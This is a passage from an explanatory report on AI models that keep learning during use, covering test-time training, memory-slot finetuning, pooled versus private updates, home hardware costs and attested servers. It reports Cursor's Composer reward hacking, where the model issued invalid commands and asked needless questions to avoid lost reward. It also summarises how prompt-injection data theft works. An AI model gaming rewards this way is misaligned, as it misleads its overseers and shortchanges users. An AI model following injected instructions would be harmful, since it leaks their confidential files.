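2. The real text arrives, and software measures the loss. If the model gave the actual token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −log p, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
3. A backward pass works back through the layers and computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.
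4. Software moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the model predicts the next stretch with the new weights.

The last step is

`new weights = old weights − η × gradient`

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The model always predicts before it trains, so its score is still a fair test.

Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced the technique in 2010 for recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry what they have read forward in a fixed-size summary. Updating the weights gave these networks a second place to store information, and many of the best later recurrent networks relied on it. Ben Krause and colleagues applied the technique to transformers in 2019. According to *Dynamic Evaluation*, a short history on Gwern's website, the technique then fell out of fashion because cloud services favoured throughput and models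 that were simple to deploy. Local models might revive it.

In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024), Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on small transformers with up to a billion weights, trained mainly on web text. They trained most of the models further on books from before 1919, then had them predict 100 other old books in a row, totaling 11.8 million tokens. In a typical run, updating the weights during prediction reduced the total loss by 1.3%. Also resetting them at the start of each book reduced it by 2.0%, because a model that had adapted to one book often did worse at the beginning of the next.

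The gains are small. The effect of resetting suggests that the lawyer's system should discard what it learned from one client's file before it opens another, but a full reset would also erase her rule about indemnities, which applies to nearly all her clients. The system would need a way to separate what it learned about one client from what applies to most of them, and Rannen-Triki and colleagues leave even the automatic choice of reset points to future work.

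Their main question was whether updating the weights could replace a longer context. They compared context windows of 512 and 2,048 tokens, using the same total amount of computation. When the model had no earlier training on books, the short window with frequent updates predicted better than the long one. With more prior training on books, this advantage shrank and then reversed, so the longer window became the better use of the computation, although updating still helped to some extent.

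*Guardian Angels* cites this result as a reason to expect that a personal model could be smaller or have a shorter context if it kept learning. That is most plausible for a user whose material differs greatly from the model's training data. Material such as commercial contracts in English probably doesn't differ much, since current models have trained on many of them. Both windows in the experiment were also tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show whether updates could replace a million-token context.

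Rannen-Triki and colleagues expect weights to be better at storing style and topic, and context or retrieval to be better at storing details. This supports giving the lawyer an adapter for her style and a text file for her facts.

### Training a model to learn in use

Dynamic evaluation is one kind of test-time training, which means training a model on the case it is currently handling. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, used another kind in 2024. For each hard problem, it generated a set of easier ones, trained on them, and then returned to the original. Systems like this normally discard the weight changes after each problem.

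Plain dynamic evaluation has a weakness that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, set out to fix. Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well if they never change, and these may be a poor starting point for weights that will change. Suppose a text consists of T blocks, W₀ is the model's initial weights, and Wᵢ is its weights after learning from the first i blocks. We can compare two training goals:

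`ordinary training: minimize the average of lossᵢ(W₀)`

`end-to-end training: minimize the average of lossᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)`

Under the second goal, the developer scores each block with the weights the model would have when it reaches that block. This means running the updates on each training text, measuring the loss along the way, and computing how a different W₀ would have changed that loss. The computation requires gradients of gradients, because every update already contains a gradient.

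The finished model compares each token directly with only the last 8,000 or so. It can retain older information only in its weights, which change after every block of about 1,000 tokens. Updates affect only the feed-forward matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second, frozen set of feed-forward matrices to protect what the model learned in training. In tests on a smaller version with 24 layers, updating one or three layers stored too little, while updating twelve worked no better than updating six.

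With 3 billion weights, this model predicted books slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it processed the text 2.7 times as fast. The model was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update, so learning in use doesn't explain all of its advantage in prediction. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its initial weights can specialize in the text at hand because later updates will adapt them to the text that follows.

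The model was very poor at recalling details. In one test, it had to find a short passkey hidden in unrelated text:

| Length of text | Ordinary transformer | End-to-end test-time training | Share of text in the last 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32,000 tokens | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99% | 6% | 6% |

The last two columns are almost identical. The model apparently found the passkey only when it was within the window of recent tokens, so the updated weights stored practically nothing of it. The lawyer couldn't rely on such a model to recall a date she mentioned fifty pages earlier.

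We estimate that test-time training on a shared server would use less memory than an ordinary cache only for contexts longer than about 58,000 tokens. In a version with 760 million weights, the method updated 88 million, or about 12%. If the example model with 70 billion weights updated the same share, each user would need 16 GB for updated weights at 16 bits each, plus 2.7 GB to cache the last 8,000 tokens. The server could then hold 30 users, whatever the length of their contexts. With an ordinary cache, it can hold 173 users at 10,000 tokens of context, 17 at 100,000 and one at a million. But the compact cache in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes less than 1 GB for a million tokens, which leaves little reason to use test-time training to save memory.

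On the short sequences developers use for most of their training, such a model also took 3.4 times as long to train as an ordinary transformer. Tandon and colleagues think developers could avoid most of the extra training time by starting from an existing model, but they haven't tested that.

Google has developed related designs. Titans attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. A later approach, Nested Learning, uses layers that change at different speeds. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu also said that people still have to prepare the training data, and that a model with several learning systems is hard to control because it isn't clear which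 one caused an error.

### When updating triples the cost

A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a model that learns from every token needs about three times the arithmetic of ordinary use. *Guardian Angels* also proposes comparing several separately trained models to measure uncertainty. Three models that all learned in use would need about nine times the arithmetic of one frozen model.

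However, when the example server writes for a single user, it spends most of its time reading the weights from memory. If it trains on 1,000 tokens together, it reads the weights only a few times. In a short conversation, this training takes about 0.13 seconds, compared with at least 2.6 seconds to generate the same tokens, so learning in blocks adds only about 5% to the time. The factor of three applies when arithmetic limits the speed, as it does when the model reads a long contract.

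The KV cache is a bigger problem. Its keys and values came from the old weights, so after an update they no longer match what the new weights would compute. The server can recompute the cache after each update or keep using the stale one. The next table shows how long the example server would take to generate 1,000 tokens for one user with a private copy and 100,000 tokens of context.

| When the weights change | Keeping the stale cache | Recomputing the cache each time |
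|---|---|---|
| Never during the day | 3.8 seconds | – |
| After every 1,000 tokens | 4.2 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| After every token | 13 seconds | 29 minutes |

These estimates ignore network delays and assume the simplest kind of gradient step. In practice, training also needs more memory. 8-bit weights are too coarse to record small changes, so training normally uses a more precise copy. AdamW, which Rannen-Triki and colleagues used for their updates, also keeps running averages for every weight. A typical setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 TB for the whole model, which is more than the example server has. The rank-16 adapter would need only 3.3 GB.

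A stale cache may do little harm. Rannen-Triki and colleagues compared a method that reused old keys and values with one that repeatedly reprocessed half of the context. Reusing them gave slightly better predictions and took less computation. However, the reprocessing method also trained on each token twice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness. In their usual setup, the oldest entries were only 16 updates out of date. In a cache of 100,000 tokens, the oldest entries could be 100 updates out of date even if the weights changed only once every 1,000 tokens.

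Training overnight avoids the problem during the day. The lawyer's new corrections would stay in a text file until the evening, when the system would train on them and discard the old cache. Recomputing 100,000 tokens the next morning would cost less than a cent. The results may also be better, since *Dynamic Evaluation* points out that training on a whole dataset in shuffled order typically works better than learning from it in order of arrival. She would lose little by waiting, because notes already make her corrections available the same day.

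Overnight training also gives the system time to select which text to learn from. If it learned from everything during a conversation, it would train on its own draft, with the uncapped indemnity, before the lawyer could correct it. It would be better to train on her final version and ignore the draft. The system also needs to select carefully from outsiders' text, since an opposing firm's contract contains many clauses she would never want to write.

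*Guardian Angels* also argues against worrying much about cost because AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a model that learns in use would soon cost what a frozen model costs today. But frozen models benefit from the same improvements, so the ratio between their costs wouldn't necessarily change.

### Learning without forgetting

Training a model on new data can make it lose old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some older data into the new training data. *Guardian Angels* estimates that replay may add as little as 5% more computation, and says developers can use public web text if the original data isn't available. It also argues that larger models forget less because they have more room to store new information separately from the old.

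The evidence on whether larger language models forget more is mixed. Transformer reports some findings that they do, possibly because they have more ability to lose, so the same damage produces a larger drop in their scores. Public web text seems a poor substitute for the private data that teaches an assistant to follow instructions. A model could keep its general knowledge of English and still get worse at doing what its user asks.

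Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that replay becomes harder as a model gains experience, because it has more and more to rehearse. They propose changing fewer weights instead. Their model has 1.3 billion weights outside a special memory layer, which contains a million slots. Each token looks up 128 slots, and the layer combines their contents. Training then changes only the slots that seem specific to the new information:

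`score of a slot = (its share of lookups in the new text) × log( 1,001 / (1 + n) )`

Here n is the number of batches, out of 1,000 sampled from ordinary text, in which the model used the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 batches scores zero, so training does not change it. In the main test, the researchers changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

They taught the model 1,000 facts one at a time, using several paraphrases of each. This resembles a user's corrections, which arrive singly and cover a narrow subject. They then measured how far performance fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

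| What training could change | Drop in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The LoRA result suggests that updating an adapter after every correction is risky, because the adapter affects every answer even though the base weights stay frozen. Updating selected slots caused a smaller drop because most questions don't use those slots.

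But the comparison used a small model and no replay, so it doesn't disprove the claim in *Guardian Angels* that replay and large models largely solve forgetting. Lin and colleagues taught the model facts in both experiments, and they acknowledge that retrieval is the natural way to supply facts today. They hope sparse updates will eventually help models learn skills such as programming, where it is harder to retrieve a useful past example.

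*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add memory slots to an existing model, so a developer doesn't have to train a new one from scratch. Updating only selected slots again caused little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the model learned less, and its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was severely damaged. A second way of choosing which slots to update preserved more of the old abilities when the new material gave only a weak signal.

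Memory slots could also suit a shared server. If each of the lawyer's 400 corrections changed a different set of 500 slots, her private copies of the changed slots would take about 0.41 GB, the same as the example adapter. The server would read only the slots each token looked up. This estimate uses the slot size from the small model. Lin and colleagues tested a single stream of updates, not thousands of users with private slots.

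### Private and pooled updates

A provider has to decide which users receive what the model learns. With private updates, the lawyer's corrections affect only her assistant. If those updates can change any weight, she needs a full private copy of the model, which costs about 20 times as much as sharing one when each user has 10,000 tokens of context. If they change only an adapter or a small set of memory slots, the server can still batch her requests with other users'. So the first general-purpose products that learn during use will probably limit each user's updates to 1% of the weights or less. A customer with many agents is an exception, because those agents could fill a batch by themselves.

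With pooled updates, the provider trains one model on everyone's interactions and serves it to all customers. This keeps serving costs low and lets new customers benefit from what the model learned from earlier ones. But if the model learns the terms of a confidential merger from the lawyer's documents, someone at a rival firm that uses the same model might get it to reveal them.

Pooled learning would also undermine a common defence against data theft. When weights are frozen, an attack through hidden instructions usually needs three things in the same context: confidential information, hostile text and a way to send data out. A careful user can prevent the attack by keeping any one of these away from the others. With pooled learning, a secret could pass from the lawyer's session into another customer's, so nobody would need to attack hers. Hostile text could also pass from a stranger's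 session into the model she uses. Transformer similarly warns that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated every time a user responded.

The danger increases as models learn from fewer examples. A method that needs thousands of similar examples is unlikely to learn a price that appears in one contract, but a method that can learn the indemnity rule from a single correction might also learn the price from a single mention.

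### Cursor's pooled learning

Cursor, a commercial code editor, has used pooled learning to train its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how accepted and rejected suggestions become training data.

They illustrate the method with a simple reward. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

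`0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25`

so making a suggestion pays only if p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and possible later edits. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, but the mathematics works properly only if the data comes from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses and trains again, which takes one and a half to two hours.

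The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers made the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would have risen by only about 1%, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in each training cycle. At that rate, Cursor receives as many requests in a tenth of a second as the lawyer makes corrections in a year, so one person's reactions would be far too few for this method, even on a machine she had to herself.

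Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it for serious declines on the company's tests. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

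Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer learned to earn reward without doing better work. In the first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. In the second, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward both times. With pooled updates, a mistake like this reaches every user of the new version, but it leaves a pattern in the data that the company can notice.

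Cursor's method probably carries less risk of copying secrets than training on the user's whole codebase would, because accepting a suggestion gives the model much less information. But an accepted suggestion can still contain a customer's code, and training makes the model more likely to produce that code again. Neither post reports a test for such leaks.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. A version for the lawyer's firm would pool updates only within the firm, keeping them from its competitors. However, the researchers say their training signal is noisy and needs large batches, so a small firm might not have enough data. Different clients' secrets could also mix inside the firm's model.

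### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in December 2026

The memory features that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe for their general-purpose assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, still add text to the context rather than change the weights during a conversation.

Some researchers expected faster progress. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning within the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. The companies may have made progress internally, but it hasn't appeared in their descriptions of how the assistants remember users. Others doubt that a separate solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human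 learning.

A customer who wants a model's weights updated every day from her work therefore has to arrange the training herself, either through a service that hosts adapters or on a machine where she controls the weights.

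## Running a personal model on one's own machine or a rented private server

Private weights are expensive on a shared server because the server can't batch that user's requests with everyone else's. A computer with one user doesn't have this problem, so a model trained on that user's work costs no more to run than the original. Training can also change any weight at any time without affecting anyone else. The limits come from the hardware. The model has to fit in the computer's memory, and the chip has to read it again for every token.

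### How fast one user's model can write

For a single user, reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the speed limit is simple:

`tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token`

A dense model with 30 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up about 15 GB of memory. A laptop that reads 500 GB a second from memory can read the whole model 33 times a second. Each token requires one full read, so the laptop writes at most 33 tokens, or about 25 words, a second. A 400-token letter would take at least 12 seconds.

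This formula can be checked against Muse Glimmer, a dense open model with about 30 billion weights that Meta released in August 2026 for home computers. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for the compressed versions, gives the speed of a 16.8 GB version on three machines. The bandwidths below are the manufacturers' figures for the fastest version of each chip.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Limit by the formula | Measured by Meta | Measured with a drafter |
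|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | 546 GB/s | 33 tokens/s | 23.7 | 37.8 |
| Apple M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 37 tokens/s | 26.6 | 50.2 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 107 tokens/s | 74.9 | 233.4 |

All three reached 70% to 73% of the limit, so the formula gives a good estimate if we reduce its result by a bit more than a quarter.

The last column uses speculative decoding. A small second model, the drafter, proposes the next 16 tokens. The main model checks them in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions, so one reading of the weights can produce several tokens. This gives a single user some of the benefit of batching. The gain was threefold on the RTX 5090 and less than twofold on the laptop chips, probably because they have less spare computing capacity for checking.

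Mixture-of-experts models suit home machines especially well because the chip reads only the experts used for each token. Poperszky (2026), in *Pipeline-Native Transformers*, explains why this matters on an ordinary processor, which can do about a trillion operations a second but read only about 50 GB in that time. That allows 20 operations per byte, and a 4-bit model needs only four, so the limit is how fast the processor can read the weights. At 50 GB/s, a dense model with 30 billion weights can generate about three tokens a second. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, which raises the limit to 33. On the 500 GB/s laptop it would be 333, although overheads matter more at such speeds. All 35 billion weights must still fit in memory, where they take up about 17.5 GB.

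Several new computers have a lot of memory but only moderate bandwidth. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) lists Nvidia's DGX Spark, AMD's Ryzen AI Halo and a family of RTX Spark laptops, all of which work best with 128 GB of memory. The DGX Spark can read 273 GB from memory a second. A dense model that filled 120 GB would generate about two tokens a second on it, while a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used a tenth of its weights for each token could generate 23.

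Software can even leave most of the experts on disk. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports on a program that runs a 1.5 TB model with 25 GB of memory, though slowly. If a model uses 49 billion weights per token, like the large DeepSeek-V4, and each weight takes 4 bits, reading them from disk at 10 GB a second takes about 2.5 seconds per token. At that speed, a 400-token letter would take about 16 minutes.

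Home machines are also slow at reading long documents, because reading speed is limited by how fast the machine can do arithmetic. A laptop that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would take about a minute to read a 10,000-token contract and about 12 minutes to read 100,000 tokens of history.

That makes a saved KV cache more useful at home than on a server. Muse Glimmer's cache is small because three quarters of its layers keep only the last 2,048 tokens. By our calculation, 100,000 tokens take 1.4 GB, which a laptop disk reading 5 GB a second could load in 0.3 seconds. The lawyer could have the model process a client's file once, then reopen it almost instantly every morning until she changed the weights or edited the file near its beginning.

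### What a user can train at home

Training takes much more memory than running a model. The usual 16 bytes per weight for full fine-tuning consist of:

- 2 bytes for the weight as used in the calculation
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for AdamW's two running averages

For 30 billion weights, that comes to 480 GB, far more than a home computer has. A 128 GB machine could hold at most 8 billion weights this way, and somewhat fewer in practice because training also stores intermediate results.

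Training an adapter takes much less memory. With a method called QLoRA, the base model stays frozen in 4-bit form, and software temporarily unpacks each part for the calculation. Only the adapter needs the full 16 bytes per weight. A rank-16 adapter covering the main matrices of Muse Glimmer would have about 96 million weights.

| What memory has to hold | Full fine-tuning | Adapter on a 4-bit model |
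|---|---|---|
| Base model | 480 GB, including training data for each weight | 15 GB |
| Adapter, with its gradients and averages | – | 1.5 GB |
| Intermediate results for a 4,000-token example | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Total | 483 GB | 19.5 GB |

The intermediate results are this small only if the software saves only each layer's input and recomputes the rest. The total then fits comfortably on a 32 GB graphics card and tightly on a 24 GB one.

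One pass over the lawyer's two million tokens of notes would take about 75 minutes on a card that sustains 80 trillion operations a second, or ten hours on the laptop, so she could train overnight on either. The finished adapter takes up 0.19 GB at 16 bits per weight. She could keep every night's version for a year in about 70 GB and go back to an earlier one if training went wrong.

She should probably keep the adapter separate from the base model. Merging the two doesn't slow the model when there is only one user, but 4-bit weights can take only a few values, so rounding could erase many of the adapter's small changes. A separate adapter adds only about 1% to the data the chip reads per token.

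To change all 30 billion weights, she could rent an eight-chip server, train there and download the result. One pass over her notes would take about two minutes of computing, so a one-hour rental at the earlier price of $16 would leave plenty of time for copying files. Training on a much larger archive would still be affordable. *Guardian Angels* describes a planned prototype that would train a model of under 100 billion weights on about 1 GB of Gwern's writing and chat logs, or roughly 250 million tokens. One pass over that much text with a 30-billion-weight model would take about four hours and cost a little over $60. The drawback is that the company running the server could read her clients' files while she used it.

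### Models for home computers in late 2026

Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 31B, Google's dense open model of similar size, fit on a good gaming graphics card or a well-equipped laptop when quantized to 4 bits. It is harder to determine how much ability a user gives up compared with the best hosted models.

Developers' own results are only a starting point. Meta reports that compressing Muse Glimmer to 17 GB reduces its performance by 1% on average across 15 benchmarks, but the loss could be larger on a particular kind of work. Edge0 (2026), which makes models for personal devices, reported in November that its model with 145 billion weights runs on a laptop at over 80 tokens a second, with peak memory of 29 GB. Edge0 also says that about 40 GB of experts are kept in system memory, so the 29 GB figure apparently leaves out some of the memory the laptop needs.

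Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch report by an independent AI testing firm, gave the model 35 on the firm's general index. That was above Gemma 4 31B, at 30, but well below Meta's hosted flagship at the time, Muse Spark 1.2, at 57. Muse Glimmer was good at using tools but weak at office work, where it scored below the human baseline. When it couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 82% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6 27B, an Alibaba model of similar size. A lawyer could reduce the risk by giving the model the relevant documents, but she would still have to check every date and citation.

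A week later, the gap looked smaller. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Alibaba's next small model had tied with OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 on the same index. He called the Alibaba model "truly astonishing". It has 27 billion weights and finished one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

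Small models may do better on public benchmarks than in real use, because developers can tune them for tests they know. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, most of which uses private data. The model now scores 6, half the median for open models of similar size, according to the firm's regularly updated page, *Muse Glimmer*. We can't compare this with its old score of 35 because the tests changed, but it clearly does poorly against its peers.

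In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single top gaming card matched the best hosted models from 6 to 12 months earlier, and warned that the lag in real use might be longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that Qwen3.5 27B, even without extended reasoning, matched the scores of leading reasoning models from less than a year before. A more recent Epoch AI estimate of the lag is four months, but it covers open models of any size, including ones too large for a home computer. Models that do fit are probably still six months to a year behind the best hosted models on benchmarks, and further behind on factual knowledge and office work.

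The hosted model may also finish much sooner. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* reports that Qwen3.8 27B, at its highest reasoning setting, took 35.5 minutes per test task on hosted servers that generated 51 tokens a second. If generating tokens took most of that time, a laptop that generates 25 tokens a second would need over an hour.

A mixture-of-experts model is a better choice here. In a newer edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, Qwen4 35B A3B shared first place among small open models and took 14.9 minutes per task, so the lawyer wouldn't have to give up quality for speed.

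### What home hardware costs

The cost of a home computer depends mostly on how much its owner uses it. Consider a machine with an RTX 5090, under these assumptions:

- It costs $4,000 and lasts four years, which comes to $83 a month.
- It stays on all month and draws 600 watts when busy and 60 when idle, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Backup and repairs cost $10 a month.
- The owner spends an hour a month on upkeep, valued at $100.

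The hosted column uses the median price that Artificial Analysis gives for Muse Glimmer, $1.20 per million tokens generated.

| Use in a month | Tokens generated | Hardware, backup and repairs | Electricity | Upkeep | Total at home | Same model, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One professional's drafts | 2 million | $93 | $9 | $100 | $202 | $2.40 |
| One agent, day and night | 194 million | $93 | $86 | $100 | $279 | $233 |
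| Ten agents, day and night | 1.7 billion | $93 | $86 | $100 | $279 | $2,060 |

In the first row, the computer is busy for about seven hours a month, and the electricity it uses while idle costs more than three times the hosted bill. The lawyer would also pay for the text she sends to a hosted model, but at 30 cents per million tokens, even 20 million tokens would add only $6.

In the second row, the cost of an hour of the owner's time determines the result. Gwern complains that people who favour local models often assume that time is worthless, and the table supports that complaint. The owner's time matters much less for ten agents, which share each reading of the weights just as they would on a private server. Hosting companies charge a median of only 32 cents per million tokens for open models of this size, but ten agents would still cost about $550 at that price.

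A lawyer who already owns a suitable laptop can leave out the cost of hardware, and generating two million tokens on it would use less than a dollar of electricity. But her alternative is probably a stronger hosted model rather than a hosted copy of the same one. According to Ackerman, Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, so the cheapest would cost a tenth as much as the home computer in the first row.

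The hosted prices above, however, are for an unchanged model. If the lawyer wants full private weights, a home computer costs far less than a dedicated chip at about $1,460 a month. If an adapter is enough, a shared server could still be cheaper than a home computer. In the earlier example, a place on a shared server with an adapter cost about $76 a month, for a model more than twice as large.

### Renting a whole server

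A rented private server gives one customer most of the freedom of a home machine without having to repair the hardware. The customer can load any open model, change all its weights and keep other people's requests out of the cache and the batch. A single H100 reads memory almost twice as fast as an RTX 5090 and has 80 GB, which is enough to run Muse Glimmer at full 16-bit precision with its longest standard context, as Artificial Analysis points out.

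Renting by the hour avoids paying for most of the idle time. If the lawyer used an H100 for 170 working hours a month, she would pay $340 at $2 an hour, and 20 hours of overnight training would add $40. She would have to save her adapter and caches elsewhere before ending each session, because rental companies often erase a machine's local disk. She would also depend on a machine being available the next morning.

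Some providers offer reserved capacity for closed models too. That gives the customer more predictable speed, but the provider still controls the weights and decides what the customer may change.

The main weakness of a rented server for confidential work is that the operator physically controls the machine. Encrypting the connection protects text on its way to the server, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the text to use it. An administrator with enough access could then read the lawyer's notes or copy an adapter trained on them.

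### How an attested server proves what it runs

An attested server is meant to keep even its operator out. The server runs its software in a protected area of memory, and the user's device checks that software before sending anything confidential. A typical check has six steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a certificate that others can use to check its signatures.
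2. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software before running it. Changing even one byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves protected memory.
4. The user's device sends a random number. The chip signs a message containing that number, the fingerprint and the public key. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old message.
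5. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then checks that the fingerprint belongs to software it trusts.
6. The device encrypts the user's request with the public key, so only the software it has just checked can read it.

The fingerprint is useful only if someone knows what the software does. Apple therefore publishes the software for its attested service, Private Cloud Compute, in a public log that it can add to but not quietly edit. Apple's devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log, so Apple couldn't secretly give one user a version that copies their requests. Outside researchers can download and inspect the listed software.

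Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for some phone features. In the published designs, Apple keeps no per-user state on the server after the reply, and Google keeps none after the session ends. The device therefore has to send any personal information as text each time. The lawyer's phone could send her indemnity rule with each request, but neither design gives her an adapter or a private copy of the weights.

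An attested server could keep an adapter across restarts by storing it encrypted and leaving the key on the user's device. After each restart, the device would check the server and send it the key. The server would then decrypt the adapter, use it, perhaps train it, and save a new encrypted version. The device should also record the fingerprint of the latest version. Otherwise the operator could restore an older adapter that lacks the user's recent corrections, and the encryption would not reveal the change.

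Every software update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to decide whether the new software should be given the key. Few users could judge that themselves.

Attestation also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract signing keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attack requires physical access, which outsiders rarely have but the operator does. Attestation therefore makes spying much harder and riskier for an operator, but not impossible.

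### Sealed servers or home machines

*Guardian Angels* considers both options for a personal model that knows almost everything about its user, and favours sealed remote servers. Gwern's case against home machines has several parts:

- Most people don't want to maintain a server. Gwern quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, who wrote that they "never will".
- A thief or a relative can get at a computer in a house more easily than one in a guarded data centre.
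- Houses have limited electricity and unreliable internet connections, and fires and floods can destroy them.
- Amateur projects can't afford full-time security staff, and attackers have repeatedly slipped malicious code into widely used open-source software.

The lawyer can reduce some of these risks easily. Disk encryption protects her files if a thief takes the computer while it is switched off. She can download the base model again after a fire, so she needs to back up only her text and a 0.19 GB adapter. The lack of professional security staff is harder to fix, especially if she lets an agent use the web. A local model that reads a malicious email can leak her files as easily as a hosted one if it has a way to send them. In Meta's own tests, attacks of this kind succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28% of the time.

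The dispute over upkeep is partly about what people want the model to do. In *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, Hunt (2026) reports getting a local model running in about five minutes, which suggests that Marlinspike's rule doesn't hold for ordinary chat. More demanding uses need more careful setup. Meta's download page warns that a common setting divides the context window among several simultaneous requests. If a request runs out of room while the model is still reasoning, the user gets no answer and no error message. A system that trains every night would have many more such settings, and usually only its owner would notice a fault.

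Advocates of local models put privacy first. Oberoi (2026), in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC*, argues that a cloud user has to trust the provider with every request, while a local user doesn't. Gwern partly agrees, and thinks ordinary cloud services are inadequate for a personal model because of the third-party doctrine. Under this doctrine, people in the United States can lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. *Guardian Angels* overstates the doctrine's effect by claiming that it destroys all privacy rights. The Supreme Court limited it in 2018 in a case about phone location records, and other laws also protect some data. But a home computer clearly has stronger protection, and its owner is more likely to know about a search.

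Gwern hopes sealed servers will solve the problem technically, since the operator couldn't read a user's data and so couldn't hand it over. That depends on the chips resisting attack, and on a service that will store a user's changing weights. Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute, as first published, don't offer that storage. For now, the lawyer can train a private adapter on her own computer, while setting up a sealed server to do the same would probably take a specialist.

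The clearest advantage of a local model over a remote server is that it works offline. It can be used on a plane, or during an outage at home if the laptop has enough charge. The lawyer could also disconnect the computer while working on a sensitive merger, which would keep the documents from leaking over the internet whatever the model did.

A local model also stays available if its developer stops offering it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users after complaints, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Losing a base model is worse for someone with a personal adapter, because the adapter is useless without it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence as part of the model's appeal to people who want to modify a model and run it locally. The licence is irrevocable, so Meta can stop distributing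 the model but can't withdraw permission from someone who already has it and follows the terms.

This last advantage comes from having the weights rather than from running them at home. The lawyer could keep a copy of an open model on her own disk, run it on a rented server, and move it to another company's server if the first company closed. She would lose offline use and some privacy, but an old adapter would still work.

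## Testing a model that differs from user to user

Nobody else uses the lawyer's private adapter, so nobody else is likely to notice if it starts to behave badly. With a standard model, she benefits from tests by developers and government institutes because she uses the same model they tested. They check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how much it could help someone build a weapon, and whether it treats people fairly.

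The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual procedure in four steps: an institute receives a model, runs its tests, writes a report, and the developer releases the model. The report is accurate only if the released model is the same as the tested one. With frozen weights, that stays true until the next version. Each kind of per-user state weakens the assumption in a different way:

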